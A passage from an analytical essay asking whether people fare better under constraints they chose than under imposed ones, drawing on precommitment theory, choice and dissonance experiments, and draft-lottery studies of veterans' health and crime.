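The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster both wrote about people who limit their own options on purpose. In Elster's best-known example, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People do something similar when they put an alarm clock out of reach of the bed. A man who wants to pray before dawn may know in the evening that he won't want to get up at 3:40. In a monastery he has a fixed hour and companions who will notice if he is missing, so he prays more often than he would alone.

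This benefit is practical, and he gets it however he feels about the rule. Choice matters because he knows his own aims and weaknesses, so he is likely to pick a limit that fits them. If a court happened to impose the same limit on a man with the same aim, we would expect him to pray just as often. If precommitment is the main benefit, how well members do should depend on how much the rule helps them do what they want, whoever imposed it.

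Losing the ability to leave can be an advantage. A monk who would leave during a bad month and soon regret it is better off if he can't. But a monk who no longer wants monastic life at all gets nothing from the vow, and he may lose years he could have spent building a different life. At first the two may be hard to tell apart, even for the monks themselves. The slow Catholic procedure for release from perpetual vows makes some sense as a way to distinguish them, because a passing mood is unlikely to outlast it.

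Precommitment is a much less reliable defence of rules that bind a whole group. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster cautioned that many constitutional constraints are ways for some people to bind others, though he had earlier treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. Parents who offered a young son to a Benedictine monastery bound him, not themselves. The Hutterites who first agreed to hold their property in common also bound their descendants, who would get nothing if they left. Even when every living member has a vote, the majority binds the minority and everyone who arrives later, so a community can choose a rule that many of its members did not choose.

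### Perhaps the choice does very little

On a deflationary view, monks do well because they have a purpose, good company and an orderly day, and because the people who would have done badly never came or have already left. *Could Wealth Make Religiosity Less Needed for Subjective Well-Being* reviews research that links religion to wellbeing through meaning, self-esteem and social support. People can get these from a way of life they did not choose. A conscript, for example, can make close friends and believe that his work matters. Strict rules may also improve the company by keeping out uncommitted people, an idea known as costly signalling.

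Some evidence for self-determination theory fits this view as well. In Sherman's survey, people who identified with their religion also reported more social support, and people high on introjection did not. If people who identify with their religion are happier, that support may be part of the reason.

Personality could also be part of the explanation. In *Trait Self-Control, Identified-Introjected Religiosity and Health-Related-Feelings in Healthy Muslims*, Briki, Aloui and colleagues (2015) asked 190 people about their religion, their self-control and how they felt. They compared a model in which identified religiosity improves self-control, which then improves how people feel, with one in which self-control leads to religiosity. The data supported both models, but the researchers preferred the first because it explained about 13% of the variation, against 7% for the second. However, they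 questioned everyone only once, so they could not observe whether religiosity or self-control came first. People with a lot of self-control may be good both at praying regularly and at looking after themselves.

Deci and Ryan would agree that friendship helps, since relatedness is one of their three needs. They disagree with the deflationist about whether autonomy adds anything for someone who already has companions and a purpose. Hardy and colleagues offer modest evidence that it does, since identified motivation often still predicted how the adolescents were doing after controlling for religious involvement. But religious involvement is a poor measure of companionship, because a teenager can attend every service and have no friends there.

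Comparing willing and unwilling entrants who live in the same unit would be a better test. A deflationist would expect any gap between them to exist on the first day and not to grow.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts differ most clearly over what happens when members can no longer leave, stop wanting what the institution offers, or were born into it. Ott's research bears on the last case. In three studies of Catholic adolescents, students and parents, people's own parents generally influenced their religiosity through identification rather than introjection. People can evidently come to hold a religion as their own even if they did not choose it, as self-determination theory allows. It is less clear that they become as attached to it as converts do, and a dissonance theorist would expect them to be less attached.

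Several of these mechanisms could act on the same monk. The table treats each one as if it acted alone, and the middle column assumes that the member stays.

| Account | Exit disappears | The member's aims change | People born into the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination theory | Little change for members who endorse the rules; harm to those who now feel trapped | Wellbeing falls as he comes to obey out of guilt or fear | They can do as well as converts if they come to hold the rules as their own |
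| Dissonance and effort justification | Those who chose to enter go on valuing the life; those kept against their will can blame others and value it less | He resists or explains away the change, especially if joining cost him a lot | Less attachment than converts, unless they later make a costly choice of their own, such as adult baptism |
| Reactance and rationalisation | Approval rises if the closure looks final and falls if it might be reversed | He settles down if leaving seems impossible and grows restless if it seems possible | They accept rules that have always seemed fixed, until they learn that others have got out |
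| Precommitment | Members gain if their wish to leave is only a passing temptation | The benefit ends and only the cost remains | They benefit only if they happen to share the aim that the rules serve |
| Deflationary view | The average falls because unhappy members remain; contented members are unaffected | He loses the sense of purpose but keeps the companionship and the routine | Like-for-like, they do as well as converts; their average may be lower because nobody selected them |

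## Experiments that give or withhold choice

An experiment can use a coin toss to decide who gets a choice, so the people who choose and the people who don't are alike on average before it starts. Surveys of monks and soldiers lack this advantage. But psychologists can randomly assign only small choices, such as which puzzle to solve or which poster to take home, and they usually measure the effects within hours or days. Participants must also be free to refuse, so even those who get no choice during the experiment have agreed to take part. Strictly speaking, then, nobody in these studies lives under an imposed constraint.

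### Choosing a task

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) pooled 41 studies of children and adults. Having a choice increased intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. People with a choice also tried harder, did better and felt more competent. In an influential 1978 experiment, some participants picked three puzzles out of six and others had to take the three they were given. When they later had free time, those who had picked their own spent more of it on puzzles.

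Trivial choices with no bearing on the work itself increased motivation more than choices between activities or between versions of a task. Self-determination theorists had expected the reverse, because they thought a choice should matter more when it lets people act on their values. The effect of choice was strongest when people made two to four choices in a row and diminished after five or more, according to an extract on York University's website. It was weaker in adults than in children, and when the experimenter followed the choice with a reward.

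An army might therefore motivate recruits by letting them decide a few things that hardly matter, without giving them any say over their service. A Trappist, by contrast, made one enormous choice and lost most of the small ones. If the results carried over to monasteries, they would count slightly against his way of life. The large choice might more than make up for the small ones, but experiments in which people pick puzzles don't test that.

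The effect of choice was also larger when the comparison group was most tightly controlled, so part of the apparent benefit may come from the harm that control did to that group. An experimenter could test this by adding a third group that has no choice but is under no pressure, for instance because only one puzzle is available.

Several studies found no benefit, or even a loss. When Flowerday and Schraw let students choose between a crossword and an essay, those who chose made less effort. Students who set their own pace in another study spent less time on the material and did worse than students whose pace the experimenter dictated. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues had an explanation for results like these, which was that choosing uses up a limited store of self-control. In one of their experiments, people who had chosen which side to take in a debate gave up sooner on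 later puzzles. (Large replications have since cast doubt on this kind of fatigue.)

Moller, Deci and Ryan replied that the experimenters had quietly pushed those participants towards one side of the debate. In their own experiments, people persisted longer at a later task after an open choice than after a pressured one. That distinction would matter a good deal for vows, because a young man whose parents have always hoped he would become a monk may have a formally free choice and still feel that only one answer is acceptable.

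The pooled result is harder to interpret because some of these experiments use yoking, in which each participant without a choice gets whatever a partner in the other group picked. Both people do the same puzzles, but only the one who chose them is doing puzzles he likes. Patall and her colleagues found a larger effect in yoked experiments than in the others, so the advantage of choice may come partly from getting what one wants rather than from deciding.

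### The doubly randomised preference trial

A *doubly randomised preference trial* can separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting what one wants, and both from selection effects. Medical researchers use it when patients have strong views about which treatment to have, and it would work the same way for rules of life.

Suppose 400 people agree to spend a month in a retreat house under either a strict rule or a relaxed one. The researcher first asks each person which rule they would prefer, and they split evenly. The researcher then tosses a coin to place each person in either a choice group or an assignment group. People in the choice group pick their own rule, while the researcher tosses a coin again to set the rule for each person in the assignment group. At the end of the month, everyone reports their wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10.

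| Rule preferred at the start | Who decided | Rule lived under | People | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The participant | Strict | 100 | 7.4 |
| Relaxed | The participant | Relaxed | 100 | 6.9 |
| Strict | A coin | Strict | 50 | 7.0 |
| Strict | A coin | Relaxed | 50 | 6.0 |
| Relaxed | A coin | Relaxed | 50 | 6.5 |
| Relaxed | A coin | Strict | 50 | 5.5 |

To measure the effect of choosing the strict rule, a researcher should compare people who chose it, who scored 7.4, with people who wanted it and were assigned it by chance, who scored 7.0. Both groups have the same preference and live under the same rule, so the 0.4-point difference is the effect of choosing. Comparing the choosers with everyone assigned the strict rule, who averaged 6.25, would give a difference of 1.15 points and overstate the effect, because half of the assigned people had wanted the relaxed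 rule.

The assignment group also shows how much of the rest is due to selection. Across the two rules, people who preferred the strict rule average 6.5 and the others average 6.0, so half a point reflects a difference between the two kinds of people. Both kinds score one point higher under the rule they wanted than under the other. In this example, then, getting the preferred rule matters more than twice as much as choosing it. If an authority knew everyone's preferences and assigned the rules accordingly, people would average only 0.4 points less than if they had chosen for themselves.

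The researcher needs to ask for preferences at the start. Otherwise, she would know only that half of the choice group picked the strict rule and averaged 7.4, and that everyone assigned to it averaged 6.25. She could estimate a score for the assigned people who had not wanted it only by assuming that choosing has no effect of its own. On that assumption, the half who would have picked the strict rule also average 7.4 when assigned to it, so the other half must average 2 × 6.25 − 7.4, or 5.1. The true figure is 5.5. The estimate is too low because it counts the benefit of choosing as a difference between people, which is the confusion the trial was meant to avoid.

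Such trials need many participants. If individual scores typically vary by about two points around their group's average, the estimate of the choosing effect from all 400 people would have a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, so the trial could easily miss a real effect of 0.4 points. Asking people what they want and then refusing it may also disappoint them, which would exaggerate the value of getting the preferred rule.

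Relying on volunteers is also a problem, because people who care deeply about how they live are unlikely to let a coin toss decide this. Those who do volunteer have consented to being assigned at random, so they are more like soldiers who enlist without knowing which unit they will join than like conscripts.

### Choosing something unpleasant

Getting up at 3:40 isn't meant to be fun, as puzzles are, but choice has also been tested with unpleasant tasks. Patall and her co-authors cite a 1965 experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people found eating grasshoppers or giving themselves electric shocks less unpleasant when they felt they had chosen to do it. Dissonance theory predicts this result.

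Researchers have more often tested the idea with essays. They ask students to argue for a policy that most students oppose, reminding some that they may refuse and simply telling the others to write. The students who felt free to refuse should end up liking the policy more. Croyle and Cooper found this in 1983 with a proposed campus alcohol ban. They had only 30 students, ten in each of three groups. The average change in attitude differed between the groups by 2.4 standard deviations, compared with a typical 0.3 or 0.4 in social psychology. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.)

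Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told students to start writing in favour of it. In the high-choice group, the experimenter told students that writing in favour of it was completely voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a form to sign. A third group was equally free to refuse but only had to suggest other topics for the university to look into.

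The reminder made students feel freer to decline. On a scale from 1 to 9, the high-choice group rated their freedom at 6.50 on average and the low-choice group at 4.44, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. But the two groups' opinions of the policy afterwards were almost identical, averaging 2.60 and 2.66 out of 9, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Any effect of choice on opinions in this experiment was too small to matter.

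Most of the students had also given their opinion of the policy at least a week beforehand. Since then, their support had risen by 1.00 point in the high-choice group and 0.97 in the low-choice group, but by only 0.47 among those who had written about other topics. Arguing for the policy changed students' minds a little, whether or not they had felt free to refuse.

Dissonance might still explain that change if it depends on acting against one's beliefs, not on having chosen to. Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group. But within the high-choice group, the most uncomfortable students liked the policy least at the end, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort drives the change. A simpler possibility is that students who spent five minutes thinking of good arguments found some of them convincing.

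Earlier researchers often dropped participants who refused to write the essay or who argued for the wrong side. These tend to be the people with the strongest opinions, so dropping them shifts the average towards the policy. The same thing happens on a larger scale when unhappy novices leave a monastery. In the replication, participants who refused or argued for the wrong side made up 11% of the high-choice group and 6% of the low-choice group, so removing them would have shifted the average more in the high-choice group. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and also ran it without them. Choice had no detectable effect in either case.

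Critics objected that students in the low-choice group had not felt especially constrained. Their average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale, so many students who were simply given an instruction may have felt fairly free, and modern consent forms may encourage that feeling. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) took the objection seriously but noted that nine earlier studies had found even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and were still reported as supporting the theory.

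Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues answered that students with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and also be harder to persuade. They also listed roughly a hundred earlier experiments of this type, most with fewer than 25 people in each group and none with plans registered in advance. Studies this small tend to exaggerate the effect when they reach statistical significance.

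The critics' objection limits how far the result applies to conscription. The replication compared students who felt rather free with students who felt moderately free, and a man who faces prison if he refuses is far outside that range. Within the range, though, the replication is much better evidence than the experiments it challenges. It suggests that people can come to accept a rule by defending it, even when told to. A conscript who has to explain barracks discipline to new arrivals might come to accept it about as much as a volunteer would.

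The replication did not test effort justification. Students only had to write an essay, which is a much smaller sacrifice than knocking at a monastery door for five days or giving up a career. The result gives reason to doubt that free choice is essential to the kind of rationalisation it tested, but it does not rule out a stronger effect when the sacrifice is large and the person made it willingly.

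### Decisions that people can take back

Some freely made choices cannot be reversed. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested the effect of this finality by teaching photography to 64 Harvard students. Each student photographed things that mattered to them at the university, made large prints of the two best pictures, and then had to give one away. Some learned that the print they gave up would leave for England at once and that they could never get it back. The others had a few days to change their minds.

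All the students in the experiment had chosen which print to keep, but only some could freely swap it for the other one afterwards. About three days later, students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than students who still could. The effect was large (a correlation of 0.45 between the condition and the change in liking), but the estimate comes from about 25 people. The difference was about the same a week or so later, when nobody could swap any more.

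A further group of students only predicted how they would feel, and they expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment because students who knew their decision was final might have chosen more carefully. In it, 60 students ranked nine art posters and then chose either their third or fourth favourite to take home. This time the experimenter waited until they had picked a poster before telling them whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice had moved their poster up the ranking by an average of 0.71 places, while the 15 who had a month to exchange theirs had hardly moved it. When the researchers described both versions to other people, most said they would rather be in the one that allowed exchanges.

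A monk might likewise want to keep the option of leaving and be wrong about how it would affect him. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people go on looking for flaws in a choice when they can still back out of it, but look for its virtues when they can't.

Later research supports the basic result. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a 2016 review, describes earlier studies as agreeing that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions and regret them more. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three studies of the reasons. Its subtitle suggests that people who can change their minds see the rejected option as better and the chosen one as worse. The effect may not hold for every kind of decision. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, compared decisions about quality with decisions about taste, and found in two studies that reversibility lowered satisfaction when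 people were judging quality. A vocation involves both, since a novice has to ask whether this is a good monastery and whether he likes living in one.

A more serious difficulty in applying the photography experiment to exit from an institution is that Gilbert and Ebert removed from the analysis the one student who swapped her print. This was sensible, because they wanted to know how people feel about an option they don't use, but the main benefit of exit goes to those who use it. Being stuck also probably does very little harm when the alternatives are two photographs that a person likes, and a great deal when he has come to hate his life.

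Gilbert and Ebert give the example of divorce in America, which became easier and more acceptable in the second half of the twentieth century. This should have raised average satisfaction among couples who stayed married, because the unhappiest couples were divorcing. According to the psychologist David Myers, satisfaction instead fell over 25 years, perhaps because a marriage that either partner could end no longer felt settled. But many other changes in American marriage over those years, including in what people expected from it, could also have caused the decline.

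### Restrictions that might not happen

The photography students had made their own decision, which they could then come to accept. In the two experiments by Laurin and colleagues, a government would set the limits, and finality again seemed to help people accept them.

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain viewed it more favourably (standardised coefficient 0.26), and those told it was only likely viewed it less favourably (−0.18, just short of statistical significance).

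Both reactions came almost entirely from students who drove a lot, among whom the two coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40. Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction. This makes it unlikely that students were just inferring from the government's confidence that the policy was good, since those who seldom drove could have inferred the same thing.

The second experiment tested that possibility more directly. The researchers told 258 Americans about a plan to ban phone use while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who read that the ban was certain in the United States attached less importance to using a phone in the car than those who read that it was certain in India. Those who read that the American ban might still fail attached more importance to using a phone in the car. A small chance of failure had about the same effect as a reasonable one.

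A slight chance of escape may therefore unsettle people about as much as a good chance, at least when they are only reading about a limit. Taken literally, this would mean that Catholic vows leave monks unsettled, because a monk can always ask Rome to release him, though many monks probably never think of it.

In a 1966 laboratory experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, participants who learned that they could not have a particular record as a gift rated it as much more desirable. But, as Laurin and colleagues point out, they could still buy the record elsewhere. People who really cannot get something may respond quite differently.

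### Deadlines and precommitment

Deadlines are a convenient way to test precommitment because researchers can count what people finish instead of relying on how they feel about it.

A well-known experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether deadlines help people stop putting work off. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated it with adult participants and did not get the original results. This weakens the evidence that binding oneself is a dependable way to work better. The implications for monasteries are less clear, because a monk does not set his own timetable and has companions to keep him to it.

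A preference trial could test the precommitment account more closely. Participants would first write down the deadlines they wanted. The experimenter would then toss a coin to decide whether to present those dates as the participant's own choice or as a requirement that happened to match it. If the benefit of precommitment is purely practical, both groups should finish the same amount of work. If those who believe they set the dates themselves finish more, seeing the deadlines as their own choice has a benefit beyond that of the deadlines themselves.

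## Conscripts, volunteers and draft lotteries

Some governments have used a lottery to decide which young men must serve in the military. No psychologist could randomly assign a constraint this severe, which can take a year or two of a man's life and put him in danger. Draftees live under nearly the same rules as the volunteers in their barracks, so military service offers the closest large-scale comparison between imposed and chosen constraint. Researchers can use the lotteries to estimate fairly well how compulsory service affected men who would not otherwise have served. Comparing draftees with volunteers is much harder, because no lottery decides who volunteers.

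### How a draft lottery identifies an effect

The United States held its first Vietnam-era draft lottery on 1 December 1969. Officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, and the order of the draw gave every man born from 1944 to 1950 a number. Local boards called men up in that order until they had enough. The last number they called was 195, according to Wang, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2021), in *The Effects of Vietnam-Era Military Service on the Long-Term Health of Veterans*. In later lotteries the cut-off was 125 for men born in 1951 and 95 for men born in 1952. Because chance set the order, men on either side of a cut-off should have been alike on average.

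Some men with low lottery numbers failed the medical examination or had a deferment, and some with high numbers enlisted anyway. Researchers therefore first compare everyone whose number came up with everyone whose number didn't, whether or not they served, then adjust for how much the draw changed the chance of serving.

Suppose a lottery divides 2,000 men into two equal groups. In the drawn group 60% serve, and in the undrawn group 20% do, all of them volunteers. Ten years later the drawn men average 6.5 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, and the undrawn men average 6.7. The draw lowered the average by 0.2 points, but it changed whether a man served in only 40% of cases. If it affected nobody else, those 40% must account for the whole drop:

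(6.5 − 6.7) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.5

Service therefore lowered these men's scores by half a point on average. Economists call them compliers, men who serve if their number is called and not otherwise. The table gives one set of invented scores that would produce this result.

| Type of man | Share of each group | Average wellbeing if drawn | Average wellbeing if not drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves either way | 20% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
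| Serves only if drawn | 40% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Never serves | 40% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In this example, veterans average 7.0 and non-veterans average 6.3, so a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that service helps people, although it harmed every complier.

The researcher can't use the lottery to measure how service affects the volunteers, because they serve and score 7.5 whichever number they get. They might have scored 8.5 or 6.5 as civilians, and the data would be the same in either case.

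The half-point loss compares compelled service with civilian life, not with chosen service, so it doesn't measure the effect of compulsion either. The compliers might have lost it through injury, boredom or a late start in their careers, and a volunteer could lose as much for the same reasons. Only something like resentment at being forced would be an effect of compulsion itself.

The calculation assumes that no man would serve if his number did not come up but avoid service if it did, which seems safe. It also assumes that the draw affects men only by making them serve, which is less safe. For example, a man whose number comes up may stay at university to avoid the army and earn more for the rest of his life as a result.

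Argentina provided an accidental test of the second assumption. Men born in 1976 went through a draft lottery in May 1994, but the government abolished conscription that August, before any of them had served. Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011) found no significant difference in later crime between men with high and low numbers. This is reassuring, although the men spent only three months thinking they might have to serve.

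### Deaths and illness after the Vietnam War

Hearst, Newman and Hulley (1986) were the first to study deaths in this way. They examined 14,145 deaths between 1974 and 1983 among men from California and Pennsylvania. Mortality was 4% higher among men with draft-eligible birthdays than among exempt men, with 13% more suicides and 8% more deaths in motor-vehicle accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Vietnam Veterans* put the excess at 205 deaths.

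Only 26% of the eligible men had actually served. If service caused the whole difference in suicide, it must have raised the rate among those who served by 86%. (Dividing 13% by 26% gives only 50%. The higher figure allows for the exempt men who enlisted, and it implies that about one in ten of them did.)

Later studies have mostly failed to find such an effect. Conley and Heerwig (2009), in *The Long-Term Effects of Military Conscription on Mortality*, examined 372,128 American deaths from 1989 to 2002 among people born in 1950–52 who died between the ages of 39 and 49. They compared the share of dead men who had draft-eligible birthdays with the share expected by chance and with the share among dead women, who were not drafted. They found no excess of draft-eligible men overall, or among deaths from suicide or motor-vehicle accidents. The sample of 246,504 men was easily large enough to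 detect a 4% excess like the earlier one, which would have raised the eligible share of dead men by nearly a percentage point.

The harm may have faded by the time these men reached their forties. It may also have been partly a chance result in the first study. Wang and colleagues note that a 1996 reanalysis with a somewhat different sample found no significant effect on suicide or total mortality.

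The lotteries also came late in the war. Farbmacher and Groh (2025), in *Killed in and after Action*, note that nearly 80% of American combat deaths had occurred by 1970. Among draftees born in 1950 who died in the war from 1970 on, 481 had draft-eligible birthdays, when about 338 would be expected if the draw had made no difference. Far fewer men born in 1951 or 1952 died in the war. Farbmacher and Groh argue that pooling the three birth years, as Conley and Heerwig did, could hide lasting harm to the men who saw combat.

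Among men born in 1950 alone, they still found no general excess of deaths between 1975 and 2007. Of the men who died, 53.74% had draft-eligible birthdays, almost exactly the expected share. But they report an excess of 1.09 percentage points among Black men, which they attribute to more dangerous service and worse care afterwards.

That finding is weaker than it looks. It is the gap between Black and white men minus the same gap among women. Black men exceeded white men by only 0.51 points, and the other 0.58 points come from Black women falling below white women, which the draft could not have caused. The estimate of about 2,700 additional deaths also looks much too high, because Farbmacher and Groh apply a percentage of deaths to all the Black men born in 1950, most of whom were still alive in 2007.

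Studies of illness found similar results for compliers. Using the 2000 census, Angrist, Chen and Frandsen found no significant overall effect of service on employment or work-related disability (*Did Vietnam Veterans Get Sicker in the 1990s?*). Wang and colleagues used national health surveys from 1974 to 2013 and also found no consistent harm to compliers. They cite two studies that used Australia's Vietnam-era draft lotteries. One found no rise in deaths between 1994 and 2007. The other found that veterans reported more disability in 2006 and were more likely to be receiving disability compensation in 2009.

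A conscript could be miserable for his whole term without it showing up in data like these. The studies can rule out some kinds of lasting damage, but they measure almost nothing about how men felt while living under military rules.

### Crime after peacetime service

Politicians sometimes propose conscription to reform young men who get into trouble. Researchers have tested this mainly in countries at peace, which removes most of the influence of combat from the results.

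Argentina chose conscripts by a lottery based on the last three digits of men's identity numbers. Those with high lottery numbers had to serve one year in the army or air force, or two in the navy. Among men born from 1958 to 1962, a draft-eligible number raised the chance of serving by 66 percentage points and the lifetime chance of a criminal record, meaning prosecution or conviction, by 0.18 points. Galiani and colleagues report that service raised the chance of a record by 0.27 points (0.18 divided by 0.66) among men who served because of the lottery, from about 6.8% to 7.07%.

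The increase is small, but the estimate is based on data from more than a million men. It also represents Argentine soldiers much better than the American estimates represent American ones, because compliers made up about 92% of the men who served in these Argentine cohorts, compared with less than a quarter in the American sample that Wang and colleagues studied.

Argentine men with high draft numbers, who were likely to be called up, failed the medical examination more often than men with low numbers. Because the numbers were random, differences in health could not explain this, so some men must have faked illness or used influence. The compliers were those who could not avoid service in these ways or did not try.

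Conscription raised rates of property crime and white-collar crime such as fraud, but had no clear effect on murder or the use of weapons. The effect was larger for men who drew numbers for the navy. There was no clear effect among older generations, whom the army had called up at 21 instead of 18 and whose employers had to keep their jobs open. Galiani and colleagues think conscription most likely raised crime by delaying men's entry into the labour market. Their evidence on jobs is weak but consistent with this explanation, with slightly lower earnings and less formal employment decades later.

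If they are right, most of this harm has little to do with consent. A volunteer who spends the same two years in the navy starts his career just as late. He may have decided the delay was worth it, but an employer will see the same gap in his experience.

In the 1990s, Sweden needed fewer and fewer conscripts, and draft board officials had a lot of discretion over whom to send into service. The board assigned each young man to an official at random, and some officials sent many more men than others. Sweden had no draft lottery, so Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2019), in *The Causal Effect of Military Conscription on Crime*, used this random assignment instead. Their estimate applies to men who would have served if assigned to a strict official but not if assigned to a lenient one.

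Service made these men 32% more likely to be convicted of a crime later, according to Randi Hjalmarsson's review of research on crime for SNS (2022), a Swedish research centre. The increase appeared between the ages of 23 and 30 and was concentrated among men who already had a criminal record or came from poor families. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist explain in an article for VoxEU that the men committed fewer drug, alcohol and traffic offences while they were serving, but that this reduction did not last. Men from disadvantaged families also earned less afterwards, while men from better-off families earned more. All groups took fewer sick days.

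Hjalmarsson and Lindquist attribute much of the rise in crime to bad influences among the conscripts. Compulsion may matter indirectly, because a draft can bring together people who would never have applied. But a willing recruit in the same unit would meet the same people, so his consent would not protect him.

Sweden restored conscription in 2017 and extended it to women. It requires young people to undergo testing but does not draft many of them, so who serves in a unit still depends heavily on how the authorities select. Hjalmarsson warns that the service and the conscripts have both changed substantially since the 1990s, which makes the 32% figure a poor forecast for current recruits.

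Results from other countries vary widely. In Hjalmarsson's review, service reduced property crime among Danish men born in 1964 and did not increase crime among Danes born in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the VoxEU article, peacetime service left wages unchanged in Britain and Germany, lowered them in the Netherlands and raised them for less educated men in Portugal. All of these men were subject to compulsion, so if compulsion did large and lasting damage wherever it occurred, we would expect the results to agree more. The effect seems to depend more on what the army gives a man to do and what he would have been doing otherwise.

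### The effects of war

War adds harms that peacetime studies cannot detect. In Argentina, the estimated effect on crime was larger for men born in 1962 and 1963, who served during the 1982 Falklands (Malvinas) War. But only about 12,500 of the 202,500 conscripts from those years were exposed to combat, and the extra effect is only weakly significant.

In the United States, the Vietnam draft seems to have changed which crimes men committed. Lindo and Stoecker (2014), in *Drawn into Violence*, estimate that service raised white men's chance of being in prison in 1979 for a violent crime by 0.34 percentage points and lowered their chance of being in prison for a non-violent crime by 0.30 points. These effects nearly cancel out, so the total number of prisoners would show almost no effect. In Australia, researchers found no comparable increase in violent crime among Vietnam veterans.

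Modern American soldiers all enlisted voluntarily, so the effects of combat on them can be studied separately from the effects of compulsion. In *The Effects of Combat Deployments on Veterans Outcomes*, Bruhn, Greenberg and colleagues used the army's nearly random assignment of new recruits to units that were due to deploy to Iraq or Afghanistan at different times. Deployment increased injuries, combat deaths and disability payments, but there was limited evidence that it affected suicide, imprisonment, education or financial health.

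These soldiers had agreed to serve, but deployment still injured and killed more of them. A researcher who compared peacetime volunteers with wartime draftees could easily mistake the harm from deployment for an effect of compulsion.

### Comparing draftees with volunteers

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how Vietnam-era service affected volunteers as well as compliers. The lottery alone cannot show the effect on volunteers, because they serve whatever their number, but it does help identify them. Men with safe numbers who served anyway must have been volunteers, so their health shows how volunteers fared after service. Men with low numbers who still did not serve would presumably never have served, so their health shows how that group fared in civilian life.

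Nobody can observe how healthy the volunteers would have been as civilians. Wang and colleagues assume they would have been at least as healthy, on average, as the men who never served, because the army turned away recruits with medical problems. If so, and the volunteers are in fact less healthy than those men, service harmed their average health by at least the difference.

In the first years after the war, the only clear harm was that volunteers smoked more. By the surveys of 1997 to 2005, service had raised the share of volunteers with health problems that limited their activities. The increase was at least 7.1 percentage points among white volunteers and at least 4.3 among non-white volunteers. Service had also increased depression, diabetes, and back and joint problems. The Upjohn Institute's *New study establishes a stronger link between military service and eventual health* (2026)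 reports that, by 2011, white veterans as a whole were at least 22.2% more likely to have died than peers who had not served.

The men who chose to serve suffered lasting harm, while those who served only because of the draw did not. At face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if consent protected people, but there are several other explanations.

Compliers were more likely than volunteers to have finished high school before the lottery. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped them use the education benefits available to veterans, and that education then protected their health. This difference in schooling may also undermine the assumption behind the estimates. Many of the men who never served had avoided the army by going to university, and graduates tend to be healthier in their fifties than men who left school early. Volunteers might therefore have been less healthy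 at that age than the men who never served, even if they had not enlisted. The assumption is more plausible for the years just after the war, when most of the harm had not yet appeared.

Volunteers may also have seen more of the war. Some enlisted before 1970, when American forces were doing most of the fighting, while men who served because of the lottery arrived as the United States was withdrawing. Their jobs may have differed too. A man who enlisted could often choose his branch or trade, but a draftee usually had to go where the army sent him. This could have made a draftee's service more dangerous or tedious even if he did not mind being drafted.

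The two groups do not correspond well to chosen and imposed service. A man who feared the draft might have enlisted before he knew his number, hoping to get a safer job. He would count as a volunteer, even though he enlisted because of the draft. Local boards had also drafted some of the men born in 1948 and 1949 before the first lottery. The method groups these men with the volunteers because they would have served whatever number they drew.

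The opposite error is to assume that every man who signed a volunteer's contract would have served without the lottery. A man who drew number 12 might have joined the air force before the army could call him up. He signed as a volunteer, but he enlisted only because of his number, so he counts as a complier. A man's group depends on whether the lottery changed his decision, not on whether he agreed to serve.

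Surveys of current soldiers' satisfaction avoid some of these problems because researchers can record how each person entered. But they exclude people who have already left. If only volunteers were free to quit, as in the first 30 days of service in Finland, this can make volunteering look better than it was.

### Isolating the effect of consent

None of these studies isolates the effect of consent. The lottery studies compare compelled service with civilian life, and the study of American volunteers compares people who differed in schooling, in when they served and probably in how much danger they faced.

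A country with conscription could come much closer by adapting the preference trial. Before any call-up, it could ask every young person whether they would enlist if there were no draft. It could then invite a random half of those who said yes to enlist, and order the rest to report. Both halves would serve for the same length of time in the same units, so if the invited half fared better, consent itself would be the most likely explanation.

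The researchers would have to follow everyone they invited, including those who changed their minds and stayed at home. They should also ask people regularly during service how they are doing, since any benefit of having chosen to serve might disappear soon after they return to civilian life.

Even then, the result would apply only to people who were willing to serve. A man who would never enlist cannot serve by choice, so his compelled service can be compared only with civilian life, and the draft lotteries already provide that comparison.

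## Health, wellbeing and survival in monasteries and communes

Monks aren't chosen by lottery, as some conscripts are, so researchers can't separate the effects of monastic life from the character of the people who choose it as cleanly as they can with military service. They can compare monks and nuns with the general population, or the members of one community with the members of another. Nearly everyone in these studies either chose the life or stayed when they could have left, so there is no comparison group living under imposed constraint. But people who chose equally freely can fare very differently, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters compared with the life that follows it.

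### Monks live longer, but nuns don't

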